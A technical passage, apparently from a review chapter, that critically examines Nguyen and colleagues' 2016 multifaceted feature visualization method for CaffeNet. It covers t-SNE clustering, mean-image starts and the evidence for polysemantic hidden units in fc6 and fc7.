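A hidden unit has no label, so it has no ready-made set of 1,300 photographs to divide. Nguyen and colleagues instead took the images that excited the unit most. They also changed the code used to determine which images are similar.

| | Class unit | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Images | about 1,300 training images with the unit's label | the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, with the highest activation |
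| Part of each image | whole image | whole image in fc6 and fc7, a patch in convolutional layers |
| Code | fc7 (4,096 numbers) | the unit's own layer, for example 4,096 numbers in fc6 or 384 in conv3 |
| Number of groups | 10 | 10 |

A conv3 patch is only 99 pixels across, too small to have an fc7 code unless the experimenter enlarges it or surrounds it with something, and either would affect the result. Using the unit's own layer avoids this problem, and it also changes what "similar" means at each depth. Two conv3 patches count as similar if they share textures and simple shapes, even when one comes from a dog and the other from a carpet.

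In a set of a thousand images, even a perfect detector of one class would have 950 images of other things, which k-means would also assign to groups. The unit might barely respond to these images, yet they could fill most of the ten groups and look like nine additional facets. Nguyen and colleagues also tried six smaller sets, from 25 to 150 images, and saw no improvement in the pictures. But picture quality is not a reliable measure of a group's purity, and they do not report how strongly the unit responded to the images in each group.

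The method can use any large collection of natural images in place of the training set, as long as the collection includes the kinds of thing the unit responds to. A kind that is missing from the collection cannot form a group, and because every search starts from a group, it will probably be missing from the generated images too.

### Ten groups, whatever the unit

Because k is 10, the algorithm produces ten pictures for every unit, whether the unit responds only to red peppers on a white background or to fifty distinct types of image. The number of pictures is therefore not evidence of how many facets a unit has. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they set k by hand, and they call finding the true number automatically an important open question. Later researchers have tried several ways of choosing the number of groups from the data.

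Green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background form three groups at k = 10, but with a smaller k they might well form one. Neither grouping is wrong, because the unit can respond to one kind of pepper in three kinds of scene, and whether that counts as one facet or three depends on how finely someone wants to describe it.

Rare types have the opposite problem. Suppose that 26 of the 1,300 photographs, or 2%, show peppers on a pizza (an invented figure). If k-means does not put them in a separate group, they become a minority at the edge of another. The 15 photographs nearest that group's centre may then include none of them, so no image shows the type. Raising k makes this less likely but splits the common types into more near-duplicates.

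When Nguyen and colleagues wanted one picture to represent a whole class, they used the group with the most images. They note that this group might contain the most typical photographs, or it might be a mix of leftover images that k-means could not divide further. In the second case, its 15 central photographs may have little in common, which would make their average a poor starting image.

### Clustering on a map that distorts distances

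Running k-means on the t-SNE map is harder to defend than the choice of k. K-means relies entirely on straight-line distances and works best when the groups are round and of similar size. Running it on the 50 numbers from PCA would have closely preserved the distances between the fc7 codes, whereas t-SNE was never designed to preserve distances over long ranges.

Still, there is reasonable evidence that a t-SNE map can show real groups in the data. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied t-SNE to 6,000 images of handwritten digits without using the labels, and the map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In a variant that used all 60,000 images to calculate the similarities, a classifier that copied the nearest neighbour's label had an error rate of 5.13% on the two-dimensional map, compared with 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with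 t-SNE, provably*, also proved that t-SNE recovers clusters if they are well separated in the original data.

Photographs with the same label are a harder case than digits because they already have a lot in common, and some differences between them, such as the size of the pepper in the frame, are gradual. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real datasets often violate the assumptions of such proofs. In their examples, t-SNE leaves strong clusters hidden, and neither different settings nor a better optimizer helps, because a map that scores better on t-SNE's own measure can show the clusters less well.

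The map can also show the wrong sizes and distances. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size because it uses a smaller σ where points are crowded and a larger σ where they are sparse. In another example, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, but at low perplexities all the clusters looked equally distant.

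For the peppers, this could mean that 100 nearly identical studio shots take up as much of the map as 100 assorted kitchen scenes. K-means would tend to make one group of each, so the experimenter would get one picture of each, although the kitchen scenes vary far more and might need several.

Apparent groups may even be accidental. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no clusters, and the map showed what looked like dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2. At a perplexity of 30, the same points spread out evenly. They recommend making several maps with different perplexities. Repeating the whole procedure would also be sensible, because t-SNE starts from a random arrangement and can give a different map each time, although van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality varied little between runs.

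More recent work shows that a t-SNE map can have a clear gap where the data has almost none. In the earlier example, the distances of 1, 2 and 5 have squares of 1, 4 and 25. Adding 100 to each square multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction, so the probabilities stay at 0.82, 0.18 and practically zero. The distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 11.18. The third image was five times as far away as the first and is now only 11% further, but t-SNE treats the two cases identically.

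Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means hardly any. For any clustered dataset, they can construct another dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but whose score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's.

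PCA breaks the exact equivalence, so the theorem does not apply directly to the 2016 procedure. But Bergam and colleagues tested PCA followed by t-SNE on 1,000 artificial points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, and still obtained similar maps from datasets whose clusters were separated to very different degrees.

The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every image has the same nearest neighbours as before. It therefore only partly undermines the evidence for the pepper groups. Two photographs that lie side by side on the map probably have similar codes, but the map cannot establish that the class divides into separate types rather than varying continuously from one kind of photograph to another.

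The literature is less settled on how the map treats outliers, such as a mislabelled photograph. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE tends to absorb them into the nearest cluster. In data on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), however, lists identifying outliers, clusters and neighbours as tasks for which t-SNE is suitable. Its conclusion comes from comparing earlier evaluations, and its definition of outlier identification includes judging whether a point belongs to a cluster. Absorbed outliers should have little effect on the mean images unless several land near the middle of a group.

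Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE unsuitable for comparing the densities of clusters or the distances between them. By that standard, the 2016 design is partly sound. It uses the t-SNE map to find clusters, which is appropriate, but k-means relies on distances, the map's least reliable feature. A simple alternative would have been to run k-means on the 50 PCA numbers and use t-SNE only for display. Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much their groups depend on the map.

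Errors in the grouping matter little if the aim is to see a variety of images that excite a unit. The groups then only have to supply reasonably different starting images, and a few bad groups produce only a few useless pictures. But grouping errors directly affect the result if someone wants to count a unit's facets or argue that two of them are truly separate.

### Publication and code

Nguyen and colleagues presented the method in 2016 at a workshop on visualization for deep learning, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It won the workshop's awards for best paper and best student paper. Their released code covers activation maximization from a mean image and center-biased regularization. It includes ten mean images each for "bell pepper" and "movie theater", so anyone can repeat the last step for those two classes. They did not release the code that computes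 the mean images, on the grounds that it is straightforward to write. But the paper does not give the perplexity, so anyone who writes that code has to choose a value and may get different groups of bell pepper images.

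## What the method showed about class units and successive layers

The ten pictures for the "bell pepper" unit differ mainly in colour, number and background. Other class units produced pictures with much less in common. The table lists the types of picture that Nguyen and colleagues describe for seven of these units.

| Class unit | Types of picture |
|---|---|
| movie theater | rows of seats and a stage; the facade by day; the facade at night |
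| pool table | balls on green felt in close-up; a table on a white background; tables in dark rooms |
| bow tie | a tie on a white background; one person wearing one; two people; cats |
| grocery store | rows of produce in various colours; a scene with a cashier; the storefront from the car park |
| restaurant | the dining room in daylight; the dining room at night; plates of food |
| convertible | cars of different colours, from the front and from behind |
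| fishing reel | reels on white, dark, blue or green backgrounds; a reel beside a fish on grass; people fishing at sea |

Unsurprisingly, the units respond to all of these. Training raises the "movie theater" score for every photograph with that label, and a unit that responded only to interiors would fail on every facade. CaffeNet has the correct label among its five best guesses for about 80% of the validation images, so most class units must respond to quite varied images. The new result is that activation maximization can produce a recognizable picture of each type.

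Nguyen and colleagues don't count how many of the 1,000 class units gave clearly different pictures, so it is hard to tell how often the method works. They hand-picked the classes shown with four pictures each, to show variety. For another display, with one picture for each of 90 classes, the workshop version explains that they selected classes whose pictures had realistic colours and coherent objects. Their comparison with older methods is fairer because it uses whichever classes the earlier papers had shown. But they judged the results by eye, call the judgement subjective, and invite readers to decide for themselves.

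### Why some "grocery store" pictures come out as fruit

CaffeNet does not always give a synthesized image the label of the unit it is meant to represent. Of the eight published pictures for "grocery store", one has "custard apple" as its most probable label and another has "fig", with "grocery store" second for both.

The training photographs partly explain this. Many "grocery store" images show rows of apples or artichokes, and arguably belong in a class for the fruit or vegetable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network learned to assign a high probability to both labels for such images. The usual error measure doesn't penalize this, because it only requires the correct label to be among the network's five best guesses. The synthesized rows of produce then get the same two labels as the real ones.

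The search also does nothing to prevent it, because it raises the score of one class unit before the softmax and ignores the other 999. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture scores 14 for "grocery store", 15 for "custard apple" and far lower for every other class. The softmax gives the two labels probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If the next few steps add more green fruit skin and raise both scores by 1, the search has raised its target score, but the probabilities stay the same.

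In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues favour maximizing the logarithm of the probability instead. Its derivative for "grocery store" (g) is

∂ log p(g)/∂x = ∂a(g)/∂x − Σⱼ p(j) × ∂a(j)/∂x

where a(j) is the score of class j, p(j) is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes. In the example, this reduces to 0.73 times the difference between the derivatives of the two scores. Fruit skin that raises both scores equally now contributes nothing, while a shelf edge that raises only the "grocery store" score still does. The resulting picture would show what separates a grocery store from a custard apple. It might also lose the rows of produce, which do excite the unit, so the older objective is arguably the better one for finding everything a unit responds to.

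### The progression from conv1 to fc8

The 2016 paper also shows four pictures for each of a few units in every layer. In conv1 and conv2, the four pictures for a unit look about the same. In conv3, they differ slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers, the number of objects begins to vary, and eventually the pictures show very different things, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance. Pictures for units in convolutional layers often show a single centred object, whereas those for units in fc6 and fc7 more often show several, sometimes in odd combinations. The pictures for an fc8 unit still vary widely, but within one class.

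In the paper's introduction, however, Nguyen and colleagues write that neurons "at all levels" are multifaceted, and that higher ones are more so. The claim about higher neurons fits their pictures, but the claim about all levels contradicts their own description of conv1 and conv2.

For conv1 the introduction cannot be right, at least if facets are separate peaks that activation maximization could find. For a patch x, a filter w and a constant b, the unit's activation at one position is

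a(x) = ReLU(w·x + b)

Among patches x of a fixed length, w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as the filter w, so the single best patch looks like the filter. Real patches that excite the unit can still differ, because adding a pattern perpendicular to w doesn't change the activation.

This argument applies only to conv1, because conv2 combines activations that have already passed through ReLU and pooling. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* suggests that units in early layers can respond to more varied images than the 2016 pictures show. Its experiments used VGG-19, a deeper classifier than CaffeNet, and covered layers from the second convolutional layer upwards. For each unit, the experimenters optimized a batch of images together, rewarding high activations and a large distance between the two most similar images in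 the batch. They then raised the weight on distance as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

In the fifth convolutional layer, rewarding distance between the images at least doubled the smallest distance between them for all 256 units, and increased it a hundredfold for some. A copy of the network with random weights showed no similar increase, so the units' tolerance for varied images came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or direction of its lines. Another responded to a circular shape of various sizes and colours in the lower half of its receptive field.

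The grid unit resembles what neuroscientists call a complex cell, which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation regardless of their exact position. In the standard model, the cell adds the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the stripes in the image have shifted by an angle φ, the outputs are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, and

cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

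for every φ. All positions excite the cell equally.

The 2016 procedure could easily miss this kind of tolerance, because the positions form a continuous range with no natural groups for k-means to find. If one group contains patches with stripes in many positions, the bright stripes in some will overlap the dark stripes in others, and the average of 15 patches will be close to plain grey. The search would then start from an image with little of the pattern that excites the unit.

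Whether a shifted stripe counts as a new facet is mostly a matter of definition. Shifting a stripe does not produce a new type of image, as moving from a cinema's facade to its seats does, so conv1 and conv2 can reasonably be described as having no noticeable facets. This description may not apply to every classifier in the same way. In ResNet-50, a classifier with connections that skip over layers, the same experiment found less diversity on average and almost no units that tolerated shifted patterns, although ResNet-50 was trained on the same data as VGG-19. The comparison did not include CaffeNet.

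The method also doesn't measure variety the same way at every layer. A conv1 patch is 11 pixels wide and could not show a pair of ostriches, while an fc6 picture covers the whole image. The codes that define the groups also change from layer to layer. Some of the growth in variety therefore comes from the procedure. Nguyen and colleagues chose the units by hand to show their facets, which makes the upper layers look more varied than a random sample might. That choice also makes their finding of no variety in conv1 and conv2 more credible, because they were looking for it.

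### Whether a picture only repeats its starting image

Every search starts from an average of 15 similar photographs, so a final picture of the same type might just be a sharpened version of that average. In that case, the ten pictures would show how k-means had grouped the photographs but provide no evidence about the unit.

In the interpolation experiment, Nguyen and colleagues started searches from series of eight blends of two photographs, and also from the two unaltered photographs at the ends of each series. If the searches only sharpened their input, they should have left the unaltered photographs nearly unchanged. Instead, the searches from the two ostrich photographs completely redrew the birds. Both results kept the general scene, but the details changed and each picture contained more than one ostrich.

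Other starts produced images that resembled them less. The first two starts at the fisherman end of the "fishing reel" series produced a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third start onwards. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain this. At the other end, the search added more fish to the one already in the photograph rather than reels, even though it was maximizing the "fishing reel" unit.

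The paper offers three possible reasons why stuffed and cut-open peppers turned into whole ones. Stuffed and whole peppers share so many features, such as shiny skin, that the starting image may favor stuffing only weakly. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the label. Or whole peppers may be so much more common in the training data that a larger range of starting images leads to them.

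The best evidence that the method did not simply copy its starting image comes from searches that started without ostriches. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 1,000 validation images that most strongly activated the "ostrich" unit. At most 50 of these could be labeled ostrich, so some groups consisted of other animals, including leopards and lizards. Searches that started from the average image of such a group still often produced ostriches, even when the group was mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

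If a search that starts near lizards ends at an ostrich, lizards are probably not a separate peak in the "ostrich" unit's activation. The paper refers to a possible "lizard" facet of this unit, which would be a fair description from the real images alone. However, the lizards may activate the unit only because they share something with ostriches, or with the places where people photograph ostriches.

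So the main object can come from the network rather than the starting image. The source of the surroundings is less certain, because a pixel keeps roughly its original colour, apart from the smoothing, where the derivative of the activation is close to zero. A blue sky behind an ostrich might be there because blue sky excites the unit, or because the search left it over from the starting image. Replacing the sky in the finished picture and measuring the activation again would distinguish the two.

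Searches that used no photographs also gave evidence of variety within a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images for the Caffe version of AlexNet. Their algorithm repeatedly altered an image at random and kept the new version if it scored higher for some class than that class's current best image. A small network generated each image by calculating each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Separate runs found quite different patterns for the same classes, and AlexNet classified all of them with high confidence. The patterns are not facets in the 2016 sense, since most of them do not look like any type of photograph, but their variety cannot have come from mean images because the searches used none.

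### Fragments or whole objects

Those evolved images led to a different conclusion about what classifiers learn. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence in them was 88%, about the same as for natural photographs, yet people could not recognize most of them. The images tended to contain a few features of the class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish for "starfish", or a grid of buttons for "remote control".

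Many of the images also repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They reasoned that a network that understood an object's overall structure should become less confident when an image contains too many buttons or pairs of fox ears. They inferred that networks like the one they tested tend to learn small and medium-sized features "rather than the global structure of objects".

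Two years later the same three researchers argued nearly the opposite. In the multifaceted paper, they write that classifiers learn the global structure, details and context of objects, and in this respect are more like generative models, which learn what whole images of a class look like. They see their pictures as supporting earlier findings by Yosinski and colleagues, among others. They also write that the 2014 paper concluded that networks ignore global structure, which is stronger than its original wording.

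The 2014 experiment shows that a network can be highly confident without whole-object structure in the image, but not that the network has learned no such structure. A network could respond to scattered fragments of a fox and still respond more strongly to a whole fox. The evolved images are also far from anything in the training set. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that this was why the network labeled them so confidently, because a classifier learns only how probable each label is for a given image, not how probable the image is. Its training doesn't require low confidence for an image unlike any photograph, so its response to one is weak evidence about how it recognizes a real fox.

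The 2016 pictures are also not strong evidence for the opposite view, that a class unit requires an object's parts to be in the right places. A search from noise and a search from a mean image use the same unit, but only the second tends to produce a coherent object, so the improvement must come from the starting image, which already has a layout. This shows only that a coherent object can excite the unit strongly. The ostriches that grew from averages of other animals are better evidence, because their starting images had no ostrich outline.

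In 2016, multifaceted pictures for "beacon" still contained several lighthouses or pieces of them, though fewer than with older methods. A typical training photograph shows one. The extra ostriches and fish in the interpolation experiment are similar repetitions. If the units responded strongly to the number and arrangement of objects, the search should have been less likely to add more.

By 2019, Nguyen and colleagues considered the matter open, and they wrote in their survey that mean images improve coherence only "somewhat". They also warned that a strong prior, which pushes the search towards natural images, can make it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the network or from the prior. A mean image raises the same problem.

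The survey describes two experiments, both on other kinds of network, that went further by checking synthesized images against altered real ones. In the first, the researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. This is good evidence that the network had learned context, so that a branch could be enough for it to include a bird in the caption.

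The second experiment used a network that recognizes activities in videos. The synthesized videos looked like collections of unrelated frames, which suggested that the order of the frames did not matter to the network. Shuffling the frames of real videos confirmed this, since the most probable label usually stayed much the same. The equivalent tests for the "ostrich" unit would be to paint out the bird or rearrange its parts in a real photograph and measure how far the activation falls.

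The 2016 results on class units also come from a single trained network. Earlier work on evolved images gives some idea of how much that matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested images evolved for one ImageNet classifier on another with the same design and training but different random initial weights. On average, the two networks gave the same most probable label for 64% of the images. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was only 17% to 21%. Evolved images are an extreme case, and the response to cinema facades probably carries over much better because both networks learn from the same photographs. Finer details, such as whether the "bell pepper" unit responds to stuffing, could easily differ between networks.

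## The 2016 evidence for hidden units that respond to unrelated things

A search for an image that activates the "ostrich" unit can start from an average of lizard images and end at an ostrich. The unit's label makes this result easy to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the hidden units of layers fc6 and fc7, which have no labels. They wrote in 2016 that these units often seem to be mixtures of very different concepts, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported this before.

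"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" gives its most detailed evidence for four units, two from each of two layers. For each unit, it shows four of the ten groups of top-activating images. Each group appears as a synthesized picture next to four real images, picked at random from the 15 that made up the group's mean image. Readers can compare the synthesized pictures with the real images, although 16 real images per unit is not many.

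### Turtles, trucks and a yellow dog

Nguyen and colleagues discuss unit 22 of fc6 the most. One of its synthesized pictures looks like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 images that activate the unit most include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so they suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit. But its groups also contain bells, human faces and trucks, which don't fit that description.

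These images may come from much further down the ranking, since even a perfect detector of underwater scenes would probably have many unrelated images in its top 1,000. A truck might excite unit 22 almost as much as a turtle does, or it might excite the unit much less and be included only because there were no underwater scenes left.

Nguyen and colleagues found that even for a class unit, the nine highest-ranked images usually include at least one from another class, although the validation set has 50 images of the correct class. A few unrelated images near the top of a hidden unit's ranking are therefore not enough to show that the unit responds to several concepts.

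Unit 461 of fc6 is harder to describe. Its groups include photocopiers, trucks and dogs, and its synthesized picture shows a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. The pictures for units 159 and 466 of fc7 are more uniform. One shows an arch and the other a quail-like bird, though the real images behind them still vary. But an arch is simple enough to appear in many unrelated photographs, so varied images don't rule out a single visual feature.

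The verbal descriptions also vary. The picture for unit 22 is a combination of a scuba diver and a turtle in the main text, but a turtle with goggles in the supplement. The picture for unit 461 is a yellow dog in one place and a yellow dog with a bathtub in another. Whether a picture counts as a mixture therefore depends partly on who describes it, since a turtle with goggles sounds like one peculiar object and a turtle combined with a diver sounds like two.

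### The same picture from different groups

For all four units, the search tended to produce much the same picture whichever group it started from. For unit 22, it produced the turtle with goggles even when it started from the average of a group of human faces or automobiles. For unit 461, it produced the yellow dog when it started from a white photocopier and when it started from a truck.

For class units and convolutional units, the synthesized pictures usually stayed close to the content of the group that supplied the starting image, so the "movie theater" unit had separate pictures of seats and facades. In fc6 and fc7, only the grouping worked. It revealed that trucks and faces were among the images that excited unit 22, but the synthesis did not turn them into separate pictures. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a penalty for moving away from the mean image's fc7 code would keep the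 pictures apart, but it brought no improvement. Someone who saw only the synthesized pictures might have suspected a mixture from the diver's goggles, but would have had no reason to suspect bells or trucks.

As with the ostrich unit and its lizards, the convergence suggests only that unit 22 has no separate peak near the average truck. The unit could still respond strongly to trucks.

### How an additive unit would produce this convergence

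The additive unit in the earlier toy example, which sums its overlaps with several patterns before applying a threshold, can do exactly this. Suppose such a unit has four perpendicular patterns of length 1: t for turtles, d for divers, b for bells and k for trucks. Giving them different weights (all invented), its activation for an image x of length 1 is

a(x) = ReLU(3 t·x + 2 d·x + b·x + k·x − 0.5)

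A pure truck image gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so trucks do excite the unit. The derivative with respect to the image is

∂a/∂x = 3t + 2d + b + k

Each step adds the same mixture, mostly turtle, to any image that the unit responds to, whether it shows a truck or a bell. Rescaling the image to length 1 after each step gradually shrinks what remains of the starting image, so all the searches end at (3t + 2d + b + k)/√15.

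| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| pure turtle | 2.5 |
| pure diver | 1.5 |
| pure bell | 0.5 |
| pure truck | 0.5 |
| final mixture | 3.37 |

In the final mixture, the turtle has a strength of 0.77, the diver 0.52, and the bell and the truck 0.26 each. A viewer would probably see a turtle with some features of a diver and overlook the rest. That is close to what Nguyen and colleagues describe for unit 22, but their experiments don't test this interpretation.

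This explanation also doesn't account for the class units, which take a weighted sum of their inputs like every other unit in CaffeNet, but whose searches did not all end at one picture. The difference may be whether the patterns can fit in the same image. An fc6 unit has a separate weight for each of the 256 conv5 channels at each of 36 positions, or 9,216 weights in total, so it can easily respond to turtle skin in one place and goggles in another. The inside and outside of a cinema each take up most of the frame, so a picture of one leaves little room for the other.

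Searches could also converge for a unit that responds to only one feature. If unit 22 responded only to round outlines, a search starting from trucks might strengthen the wheels, a search starting from faces might strengthen the heads, and both could end at goggles. The convergence alone therefore cannot show how many things the unit responds to.

### Competing explanations for the mixtures

Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations and don't choose between them. One is that the groups are impure because k-means may have put turtles, divers, whales and sharks together. Their average would then already be a mixture, and more groups or a different objective might separate them. This could explain why a picture looks like a hybrid, but not why a group of automobiles produced the same hybrid, because that search started from a clearly different image and moved away from it.

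The unit may also really combine unrelated things. Units in fc6 and fc7 contribute to the scores of many classes, so training doesn't directly push each one to respond to a single kind of object. The unit might instead represent an abstract concept that is useful for many classes, such as "something underwater". Turtles and sharks fit that concept, but trucks don't, unless the trucks are leftovers.

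A much simpler possible explanation is that the unit responds to circular outlines of various sizes. Goggles, bells, heads and wheels are all roughly round, so the unit could be responding to one shape in photographs whose labels are unrelated.

The last suggestion is that the units belong to a distributed code, in which the meaning lies in the pattern across many units. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, give a helpful example of how this can work. Unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both activations are either 0 or 1, a unit in the next layer can calculate

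ReLU(A + B − 1)

This gives 1 for a car wheel and 0 for a cat ear or a dumbbell, so the other meanings of A and B don't cause errors. In a network that works like this, unit 22 may have no good name on its own.

A unit for round outlines would be monosemantic, meaning that its strong responses all fall under one concept, whereas a unit for turtles and trucks would be polysemantic. A unit for "something underwater" falls in between, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says that what counts as a shared meaning is subjective.

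### Maps of the pixels behind a response

To decide between the explanations, Nguyen and colleagues tried to find which pixels in the real images caused the activation. If the unit responds to wheels in one photograph and goggles in another, a map of those pixels should at least show which part of each photograph the unit is responding to.

Nguyen and colleagues used two methods. One was deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to trace a unit's response to grass in the background. Its maps were so noisy that the important regions were hard to identify. Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation had found the same problem.

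The other method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the unit's activation and divides it among the unit's inputs according to how much each contributed. If three inputs contributed 5, 3 and 2 to a total of 10, they receive half, three tenths and one fifth of the relevance. The method repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, which produces a heatmap of the image. The exact rule for dividing the relevance varies between versions.

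For unit 22, the heatmaps highlighted the outlines of scuba divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and automobile wheels. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the unit fires for a variety of objects, but that the heatmaps were compatible with an amalgam, a distributed code or a simple feature such as curved lines. They wrote that "it is unclear exactly what feature this neuron detects", and came to the same conclusion for many other units in the two layers.

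This outcome is not very surprising, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not how the network uses it. We would expect a bright ring around a wheel whether the unit detects wheels or circles. Changing the images would be more informative. An experimenter could measure the unit's response to a plain circle on a grey background, or to a truck with its wheels painted out. If the unit responded as strongly to the circle as it does to a turtle, there would be little need for the other explanations.

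### Random directions as a comparison

The idea that single units have no special meaning was already current. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the top-activating images of single units with those of random combinations of units. They ranked images by

v·φ(x)

where φ(x) is the layer code of image x and v is a list of weights, called a direction. If v has a 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others, the ranking is the usual one for that unit. If all the weights are random, the ranking uses a mixture of the whole layer.

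Szegedy and colleagues did this for a small network trained on handwritten digits, using its test images, and for AlexNet, using the ImageNet validation set. In both networks, the top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. They inferred that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. If they were right, it would not be surprising that a unit such as 461 responds to both photocopiers and dogs.

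The digit examples from Szegedy and colleagues also show that the number of concepts a unit seems to respond to depends on how its images are described. The top images for one unit are a mixture of 5s, 6s and 9s, which would count as three concepts by label. They describe the unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the upper left, which is the same kind of explanation as the goggles.

The experiment is limited because it relied on judging images by eye and displayed only about ten digits per row. The top images for any direction are also likely to resemble each other somewhat, because images that score very highly on the same weighted sum often have similar codes, and images with similar codes tend to look alike. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the top 1,000 images, which could vary much more. The two papers can therefore both be right, even though one found coherent images for single units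 and the other found mixtures.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested the claim about random directions numerically. They marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with one of 1,197 concepts. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of all of them without losing information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It also fell considerably, though by less, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

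This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues for conv5, where single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. It doesn't settle the question for fc6 and fc7, because the measure needs a map of positions and fully connected units have none. Even in conv5, the measure wouldn't reveal that a unit matches several concepts, because Zhou and colleagues keep only the best match for each unit. A unit for dogs and flowers would count as a detector of one of them.

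They then retrained the fully connected layers on the rotated activations, and accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The later layers can evidently work without individually interpretable units in conv5, since each fc6 unit can combine all the conv5 units with suitable weights.

### How later papers cite the evidence

Black and colleagues write that the 2016 paper contains the earliest mention of polysemanticity they could find in machine learning, and they refer to its display of the four units in fc6 and fc7. They mention that Hinton discussed units with several features in 1981, and that neuroscientists study the same phenomenon under the name "mixed selectivity". They also say that Nguyen and colleagues identified a unit that responds to unrelated features, which is more definite than the 2016 paper's own conclusion. The 2016 paper shows that the top 1,000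 images for a few units fall into very different groups, but it doesn't establish whether the units respond to those differences or to something the groups have in common.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, list the 2016 paper among the works on feature visualization that provided "compelling evidence of polysemanticity", because the synthesized images often showed a mix of unrelated objects. For these units, however, the evidence came mostly from the real images, where the bells, faces and trucks appeared. The synthesized images for unit 22 showed a turtle with goggles every time. A mixed synthesized image is also weak evidence, since the search that produces it can leave unrelated-looking fragments even in the image for a class unit.

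Other works leave the paper out. In their passages on polysemantic neurons, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites work from 2018 onwards and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits a 2022 paper on superposition. The omission is understandable because the original claim was so tentative.

Nguyen also co-authored a much larger study of the same kind of network. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) cite the 2016 paper for the view that fc6 units often combine different concepts. They used a later synthesis method to make 100 pictures for each of several thousand AlexNet units, and asked at least five people per unit whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 59.3% of the class units in fc8, but for only 3.1% of the fc6 units tested, which were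 a random half of that layer.

The low figure for fc6 fits the impression that its units are hard to name, but it doesn't show that they are mixtures. People were told to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responds to round outlines would get a no, just like one that responds to both turtles and trucks. The figure for conv5 was almost as low, at 4.3%, although Nguyen and colleagues had reported no such mixtures there.

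Gale and colleagues also ranked real images, using the 721,536 training images that AlexNet classified correctly. With so many images, a unit's top images are less likely to include weak matches. Some units had very uniform top images, such as unit 1199 of fc6, where 59 of the top 60 were monarch butterflies. Such units were rare, however, and only 14 of the 2,239 units they examined in fc7 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from a single class. This is much broader evidence of variety than the four cases from 2016, but it has the same weakness, because a unit that responds to dogs of many breeds would also have top images from many classes.

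The 2016 cases come from two layers with 8,192 units between them, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of those units looked like mixtures. The cases also provide little evidence about convolutional channels, where the searches did not converge in this way. Later examples of polysemantic units in image classifiers are often channels. For instance, Black and colleagues show one in a late layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles. GoogLeNet has no hidden layers like fc6 and fc7, so evidence from those layers can't be assumed to apply to it.

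## Telling a polysemantic unit from a unit with several facets

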